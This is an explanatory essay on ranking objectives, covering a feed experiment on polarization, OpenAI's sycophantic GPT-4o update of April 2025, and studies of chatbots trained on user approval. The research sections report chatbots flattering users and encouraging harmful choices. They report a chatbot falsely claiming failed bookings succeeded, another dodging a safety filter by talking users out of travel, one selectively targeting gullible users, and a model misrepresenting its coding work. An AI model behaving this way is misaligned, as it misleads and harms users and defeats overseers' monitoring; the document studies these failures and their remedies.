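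Suppose a man writes movingly about losing his job and blames immigrants for it. His post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity. A neighbour's post about retraining as an electrician scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 on the same measures. The first ranker uses only the bridging score, so it puts the man's post on top. The second subtracts half of the persuasion and toxicity scores from the bridging score. This gives the man's post 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.30 and the neighbour's 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.40, so the neighbour's post ranks first.

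Neither formula has a term for predicted engagement, and both score every post that has text, so they replace the ranking objective rather than demote particular posts. But the platforms still chose which posts to send, largely by engagement.

The other three rankers changed which posts were in the feed:

- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political 20% of posts with ones that run against expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California.
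- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. A post needed at least 3 out of 5 from each.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to subjects in the user's feed, up to 15% of the total.

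Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking. A post with predicted ratings of 5 from Democrats and 2 from Republicans fails, while one with 3 from both passes. Community Notes uses ratings from real people who usually disagree, whereas Diverse Approval relied on a model's predictions of how each party would rate a post. The team hadn't systematically checked those predictions.

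### A little less polarization and a slightly worse experience

The main measure of affective polarization combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from each. Across all five rankers, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Experience on the platforms (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
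|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

There is some evidence that polarization fell, but it is weak. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If those were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 40%. All five estimates point the same way, which is reassuring, but they share a control group, so an unusual control group would have affected them all. The widely quoted drop of 1.5 points in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties is just short of significant, with a 95% range from a drop of about 3 points to almost no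 change. Among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, the effect on polarization was about half as large and not significant.

The differences between the rankers are weaker still. The two bridging rankers, for example, aren't statistically distinguishable, so the study can't establish that penalizing toxic posts made the difference. Diverse Approval did worst on polarization and reduced time on X by about a sixth. That is a poor result for ranking by approval across political divides, but the study tested only one version, which used a language model in place of the public.

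The paper's summary reports more negative experiences on social media. The measure combines four questions, about meaningful connections, learning something useful, being affected negatively, and seeing content that was bad for the world, so a lower score could mean fewer good experiences instead of more bad ones. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes were mainly responsible for the result. Both added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, suggests that more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer".

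Well-being, support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news didn't measurably change. Even Add News, whose designers wanted to increase news knowledge, had no detectable effect on it.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. People spent only about 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes a day, respectively, on these platforms on their computers, so the changes are roughly 7%, 11% and 11%. The team doesn't know why X differed. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform's current ranking may not be the best even for its own business, and that a healthier feed need not reduce the time users spend on the platform.

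This may be too optimistic about X. The pooled figures for time are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone, while a simple average of all five gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes. The rankers started on different dates, so the pooled estimate may mainly reflect the two that started first. The extension also couldn't record phone use, so someone who spent 20 more seconds a day on X at a computer may have spent 20 fewer on their phone.

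### Why a week moved people more than six months

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 in the earlier experiment on X, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.1 is a rise in warmth towards the opposing party. The 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one, which can narrow partly because they cool towards their own. If half of the change came from warmer feelings towards opponents, the comparable figure would be about 0.7, or a third of the earlier result.

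Participants in the earlier experiment also had much more exposure to the altered feeds each day. Piccardi and colleagues asked them to use X daily, only in a browser, and participants had it open for an average of 44 minutes a day. All of them identified with one of the two parties, and at least 5% of each person's feed had to be political. In the six-month study, participants spent a few minutes a day on the altered feeds and could open ordinary feeds on their phones. Its researchers also altered only the first 50 or so posts each time a page loaded.

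The timing of the surveys may also matter. Participants in the shorter experiment answered questions about the opposing party the day after the experiment ended, when the effect may have been strongest. Over six months, an effect could partly wear off or build up slowly. The longer study can't distinguish these possibilities well, because only 3,739 people answered its last survey.

The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no measurable change in polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team attributes the difference in results mostly to what those experiments changed, since a chronological feed or a limit on reshares doesn't specifically favour constructive posts. But the results may not conflict, because an effect of 0.03 is within the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider typical of even large ranking changes.

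### Does 0.03 matter?

A shift of 0.03 standard deviations is small for one person. If attitudes follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile for polarization.

Even a small effect may matter, because a platform can change its ranking for everyone at once. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in warmth between the parties in the United States has widened by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a 1.5-point reduction would reverse two and a half years of it. They also cite a review in which other methods of reducing polarization, mostly one-time interventions, moved people by an average of 5.4 points, more than three times as much. But the review raised doubts about whether such effects last, and methods such as guided conversations are hard to deliver to a whole country.

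The comparison with the yearly trend can mislead, though, because the new ranking would lower polarization only once. If the trend continued at the same rate, the gap would return to its old size in two and a half years.

A small average shift can still affect many people at the extreme. Suppose a platform has 100 million users and the most polarized 5% are the ones likely to cause trouble. If everyone became 0.027 standard deviations less polarized, about 4.7% would be above the old threshold instead of 5%, or nearly 300,000 fewer people. This assumes that extreme partisans move as much as everyone else, which the pooled average can't show. Support for partisan violence didn't fall, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

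Stray and colleagues expect their methods to have larger effects if a platform adopted them, because the change would reach phones, people who became less polarized would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. The first reason is the strongest, since most social media use happens on phones. The other two are plausible, but an experiment that changes feeds for a few thousand people can't test them.

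### Someone has to choose the goal

A platform that adopts one of these rankers also adopts its designers' view of healthy politics. The formula that includes toxicity lowers a post's score for anger at people who seem to have violated the poster's values. Tenants who post angrily about a gas leak their landlord has neglected would lose reach, as would someone who makes up a scandal. Some Facebook staff raised a similar concern when they defended the angry reaction on behalf of protest movements. The experiment on X counted eight attitudes against a post, including opposition to bipartisan cooperation, although a person can have good reasons to oppose a deal that both parties support.

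Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not get rid of it. The status quo isn't neutral either, since somebody chose engagement as the goal, and Twitter's users didn't even want the political tweets it selected. But this doesn't settle who should choose the alternative, because a company that can quietly change its ranking to reward compassion can also change it to reward support for a government.

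Ranking by stated preference can favour attacks on the other side, as it did for Priya, even though it seems to leave the choice to users. Ranking by approval across divides gives each side a veto, which protects both from the other's propaganda, but someone has to decide which sides count. A post about a small religious minority's legal troubles may interest neither the average Republican nor the average Democrat, and would then rank low however accurate it was.

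Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building tools that would let people choose or create such feeds on Bluesky, a social network open to outside developers. Letting people choose their feed answers much of the objection for those who do so. But few people change their settings on most platforms, and those who seek out a feed that reduces partisan hostility are probably not the most hostile partisans. The company still has to pick a default for everyone who doesn't choose.

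### Writing for the classifier

People who post will also learn what a new objective rewards. Politicians might respond by writing more constructively or by only pretending to be constructive, and these experiments can't show which would happen.

The team planned to reward nuance in the two bridging rankers but dropped the idea after finding that the nuance classifier responded mostly to a comment's length, even though no one was trying to fool it. On a platform that used it, people could have gained reach by padding their posts. The qualities the remaining classifiers measure also look easy to fake. A campaign could open an attack with a personal story and a few respectful words about the other side, and a propagandist could pose as a disappointed Democrat to seem ideologically surprising.

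Approval from real people on both sides would be harder to manipulate than a language model's prediction of it, because a writer can test drafts on a similar model until one scores well. But organized partisans can pretend to belong to the other camp, and new posts have no ratings from real people yet.

Ranking can also rely less on how a post is worded. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month test of a feed that reduced the reach of people who post unusually often and made toxic posts less likely to appear. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. Prolific posters couldn't avoid the limit on their reach by writing politely, but they might by opening several accounts.

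## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

Training adjusts an AI assistant directly towards answers that score well, whereas people who post on social media have to work out for themselves what a ranking formula rewards. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

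When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times, 2025). Other answers were more worrying. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

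### How thumbs ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a separate reward. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't explain what that signal measured.

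In a hypothetical example, someone shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw, and the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one. Users prefer the flattery, so the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.20 higher. A second change, perhaps to memory, adds another 0.15 in its favor. Either change alone would leave the candid answer with the higher total, but together they put the flattering answer 0.05 ahead, and training makes answers like it more common. OpenAI had tested many of its changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

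OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither of its two accounts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from staff who examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

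Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs ratings as a separate reward for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as one of the company's normal ways of shaping a model. Both can be right if OpenAI had already used the ratings somewhere in training, but not as a separate reward.

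### Why the tests looked good

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of requests, which it calls offline evaluations. These covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. But no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, rather than ordinary ones such as someone asking for an opinion on their café. OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test by then, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

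OpenAI then tried a handful of candidate versions on small groups of users and compared the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back the next day.

This trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts such ratings. Facebook had a similar problem after 2018, when it rewarded posts for attracting comments and also used comments to judge its feed's success.

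According to OpenAI, some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

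The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but agree that OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI now says this was "the wrong call".

It is less clear why people liked HH in the trial when so many complained after the launch. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being called a genius once but tire of it within a week. After the launch, people could also compare screenshots, and a compliment means less when everyone gets it. But the complaints came from the most vocal users, so most people may still have liked the model.

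### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the release began.

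Willison compared the old and new system prompts. The old one included "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". He first thought the old wording had caused the sycophancy, but corrected himself after OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't. Other observers had noticed that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The new instructions were a stopgap until OpenAI could replace the model.

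The rollback also fixed less of the problem than it seemed to. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those included the restored version, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had made gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore restored a balance of rewards that already favoured flattery more than OpenAI wanted.

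### What OpenAI did next

Over the following six months OpenAI used both kinds of remedy:

| Date | Response | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | New system prompt | Answers |
| 28–29 April | Rollback to the March version | Objective |
| 2 May (announced) | Sycophancy tests before release, and power to block a launch over behaviour | Launch decisions |
| By 4 August | Changed use of user feedback | Objective |
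| 4 August | Break reminders in long sessions | Users |
| 7 August | GPT-5, with a sycophancy score in its reward | Objective |
| September | Routing of sensitive conversations to other models | Answers |
| September (announced) | Parental controls | Users |
| October | Retraining for distress and emotional reliance, with new tests for both | Objective and launch decisions |

The system prompt doesn't fit neatly into either category. It applies to every answer rather than picking out harmful ones as a moderator would, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. OpenAI considers system prompts easy to change but less powerful than further training.

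The promise about launches may be the most important item in the table, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when user trials look good, and even if the only evidence is an expert's impression. Outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps that promise, since they seldom hear about models a company decides not to release.

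OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced break reminders. After a long session, a pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break. The pop-up lacks the appeal of the celebrity sleep reminders that backfired in China, but it doesn't change what ChatGPT says to someone who presses "Keep chatting".

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through an answer. It had found in tests that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said later in September that the switch happened message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that ChatGPT didn't notify users of the switch but would tell them which model was active if they asked. By October, OpenAI was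 sending many of these messages to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead, according to one of its safety documents (OpenAI, 2025).

Like other moderation, routing works only when software detects the problem. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later. Routing also does little about everyday flattery, since a person asking about a cereal café shows no sign of distress.

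Parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. They help only families that set them up. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) describes protecting more teenagers by using software to estimate which users are under 18.

### Training against flattery

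GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of OpenAI changing the objective. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations typical of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The score works like a quality term in a social media feed's ranking objective.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5's fast model | GPT-5's reasoning model |
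|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed requests (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Prevalence in early live trials, compared with GPT-4o | – | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users | – |

The fast model's score on fixed requests is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the drops in live use, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the choice of test questions. These figures are preliminary and come from OpenAI. It is also unclear from OpenAI's description of the method whether answers were scored the same way in testing and training. If they were, part of the gain could come from the model learning to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer recognizes. For example, the model might stop calling an idea genius but still leave out the main reason the idea would fail.

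People's dependence on ChatGPT, a related problem, remained after OpenAI reduced the flattery. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained the default model with help from mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an automated grader judged 97% of the new model's responses acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o on such conversations.

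The clinicians' smaller figure comes from human grading against a different baseline, so it doesn't contradict the software's result. Clinicians also disagreed fairly often about what a good answer was, reaching the same verdict on 71–77% of responses across all the mental health topics. An automated grader that rates 97% of answers acceptable may therefore be applying one view of good care more consistently than experts would.

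OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

Outside researchers also found progress. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A lab at MIT found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. Neither test measured flattery directly.

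### What OpenAI knew about return visits

In its two accounts of the April 2025 update, OpenAI said little about how often people came back to ChatGPT. In the second, it mentioned "usage patterns" among the measures in its live trials. That August, the company wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but that it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

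Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Turley told them that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, which was controversial among researchers who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important yardstick. In October, after users complained that GPT-5 was cold, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

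Of the four levels described for feeds, the thumbs ratings belonged to the scoring formula, the return rate to the launch test, and the 5% target to the company's goals. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained HH directly to bring people back. But if flattery brings people back, choosing the candidate with the highest return rate favours flattery even without such training.

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that return visits are a sign of usefulness. They often are, but counting them doesn't separate users who got useful help from users who want to hear again that they have made a great discovery. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

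OpenAI already had some reason for caution. In late 2024 it worked with MIT on a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab describes this as a correlation, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Even so, the finding makes heavier use a doubtful measure of success.

Three former US consumer protection officials asked in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) whether companies had tested sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour to see which kept more users. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to that test in April, and the flattering version did better.

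By November 2025 OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, filed one in August over his suicide that April. According to the Times, chat logs show that ChatGPT periodically suggested he call a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. He had begun talking to it about suicide in March, before the withdrawn update, so the update's five days in April can't explain the case. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were weak in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

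### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI intended to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. GPT-4o stayed available. When OpenAI began routing GPT-4o users' emotional conversations to other models that September, Turley acknowledged their "strong reactions."

In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could then choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Offering this choice respects different tastes, as OpenAI had promised in April, but it leaves the decision partly to the people who most want ChatGPT to agree with them.

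On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and four other older models from ChatGPT. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) described GPT-4o as still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Users' attachment to GPT-4o had helped keep it available for six months after OpenAI had a less sycophantic replacement. User approval can therefore delay the removal of a sycophantic model even when that approval is no longer used in training.

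### Sycophancy figures in 2026

OpenAI's recent system cards make it hard to tell whether the improvement has lasted. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. Its closest measure is emotional reliance, which OpenAI tests in long, deliberately difficult conversations between the model and simulated users. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users, followed OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its messages, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI treats the two results as comparable.

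On self-harm, the same kind of test found a statistically significant drop, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during live trials, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The decision is a little like the one in April 2025, when OpenAI gave good results from users more weight than a warning from another source. But these trials are much better evidence because they measured harmful responses rather than user satisfaction. They may still miss rare failures that a deliberately difficult test is meant to find.

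The safety overview at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) doesn't mention sycophancy either. The card reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, and that Sol misrepresented its work on coding tasks about four times as often as Astra. Honest reporting is related to candour, since both can mean giving unwelcome news, but a model that admits its code failed could still overpraise a user's novel. OpenAI may well be running the sycophancy tests it promised, but the emotional reliance and coding results don't show how its newest models compare with the sycophancy score of 0.052 from August 2025.

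Anthropic has published figures on sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. According to the company's description, quoted by Willison, it used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

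Flattery was most common on the subjects where it is hardest to check. Claude can point to an error in someone's arithmetic, but it gets only one partner's account of a quarrel. Anthropic's 9% figure can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, because Anthropic counted whole conversations on selected subjects and used its own definition.

Anthropic has also compared successive models on a test set called Petri. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of companies' claims. OpenAI reported a similar improvement for GPT-5. Both companies were testing their own models, and Anthropic has since released newer Claude models.

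OpenAI hasn't said that it stopped training on what users like. In April 2025 it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that is still a form of approval, and a user who spent months happily but wrongly believing they had overturned physics would count as satisfied. By August it had "changed how we use feedback", but it didn't explain how. It also trained GPT-5's router, which picks a model for each request, on signals including how often users preferred the responses and measured correctness. The August 2026 card lists information that users "provide or generate" among the training data. That could include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI doesn't specify, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed the reward behind the April update or only reduced its weight.

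## Filters and reward changes tested on assistants

Companies seldom publish how they train assistants on user approval, but researchers have trained models this way in experiments and recorded what the models learned. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported an early experiment about five months before ChatGPT's sycophantic update. It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each round of training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot then talked to more simulated users.

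| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a problem such as drug use | Support for what the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of an error | To claim that the booking had worked |
| Asking whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
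| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds, but the simulated users were set up to reward them. Williams and colleagues accept that many real users wouldn't.

They therefore ran the drug-use setting again with a mixed population of users, each with a short background description. Most came across as independent and rewarded sensible advice, while as few as 2% came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage this minority and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when the descriptions didn't state that the minority were gullible.

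Behaviour this selective is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users get harmful answers, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

### Filtering what the chatbot learns from

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that kept users' ratings as the reward. In one, much like content moderation, another model read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tested four versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

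In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoided both the filter and the bad rating for a failed booking, and a user would be less likely to notice it than a missing ticket.

The filter caught most of the harmful conversations about drugs and politics, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that passed. Zuckerberg had described a similar problem with borderline posts on Facebook.

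The other remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful advice in the drug-use setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The researchers also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, but reading this wouldn't have helped much either, because it almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user.

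The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The users were simulated and the models were small by current standards, although the same pattern appeared in a model more than three times as large.

### Meta's test with real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried a similar reward on the public. The Meta AI chatbot lets users add a heart to a reply, though only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety that came from expert raters. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in the second week.

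They then compared three versions in live use, each with at least a million user messages. The weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

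A million replies would normally get about 1,000 hearts, so the strongest version's 28% gain means roughly 280 more. But its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues say in their summary that the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which their figures don't support. They preferred the version with the smaller weight.

The team had chosen hearts as a training signal because they were linked to people coming back. But people often give a heart at the end of a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one, so the model learned to end conversations. In one case it kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

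The trial found a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It didn't measure sycophancy. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model scored even justified refusals low. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier again helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety scores still fell. They suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. Like YouTube's multiplication of predictions, this would make it harder for a high score for hearts to offset a low one for helpfulness, but they haven't tested it.

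### People rate flattery highly

More accurate predictions of what users like wouldn't solve the problem if users like being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that *Science* published in 2026, tested this on personal advice and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. On everyday questions, human advisers endorsed what the asker had done 39% of the time. The models' average was 47 higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 86%. These rates exclude answers that neither endorsed nor rejected the action, which were the majority for a typical model.

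The models also excused people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these writers had behaved badly, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering assistant or a more candid one. The flattered group rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the assistant's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the other experiment, 804 people read advice about invented conflicts and showed the same pattern.

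Nobody could check who was at fault in the live conversations, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated. The willingness to return was also only an intention that people stated after a single chat. Still, flattery raised the ratings people gave right after an answer, which is a problem for anyone who trains on such ratings.

Public training data shows some of the same preference. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets that record which of two answers people preferred. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and hedging, but they were no more likely to accept a doubtful premise or to avoid recommending real action.

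### How much of the flattery comes from approval?

Removing approval from training might still leave a sycophantic assistant. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to continue text, then to imitate example answers, and finally trains on preferences between answers. On all three sycophancy tests, every model's score after the imitation stage was at least 92% of its score after preference training.

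Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In Tülu 3, it raised the rate of echoing users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0% but lowered the rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure from 50.9% to 45.1%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose their data more carefully from the start, and that blaming users' preferences understates developers' responsibility. That seems right for models' general tendency to agree. But the study didn't test adding a separate reward based on feedback from a product's users, which can make an already agreeable model too agreeable. It therefore doesn't rule out thumbs ratings as a cause of the problem with ChatGPT's April update.

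Cleaning the preference data may also be hard. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model became just as sycophantic when trained on less than 30% of one large preference dataset as when trained on all of it. The paper argues from this that the signal for sycophancy is spread thinly through the data, so simple filtering won't remove it. But the smaller samples were chosen at random, so a filter that could identify the worst examples might do better.

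### Asking for criticism

The simplest remedy is to ask the assistant to be candid. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence requesting direct advice "even if critical" and tested eight models on 4,000 of the Reddit posts. The community had blamed the poster in half of them.

| Model | Blamed posters excused, before → after | Blameless posters blamed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
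| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% |
| Average of eight | 44% → 27% | 25% → 42% |

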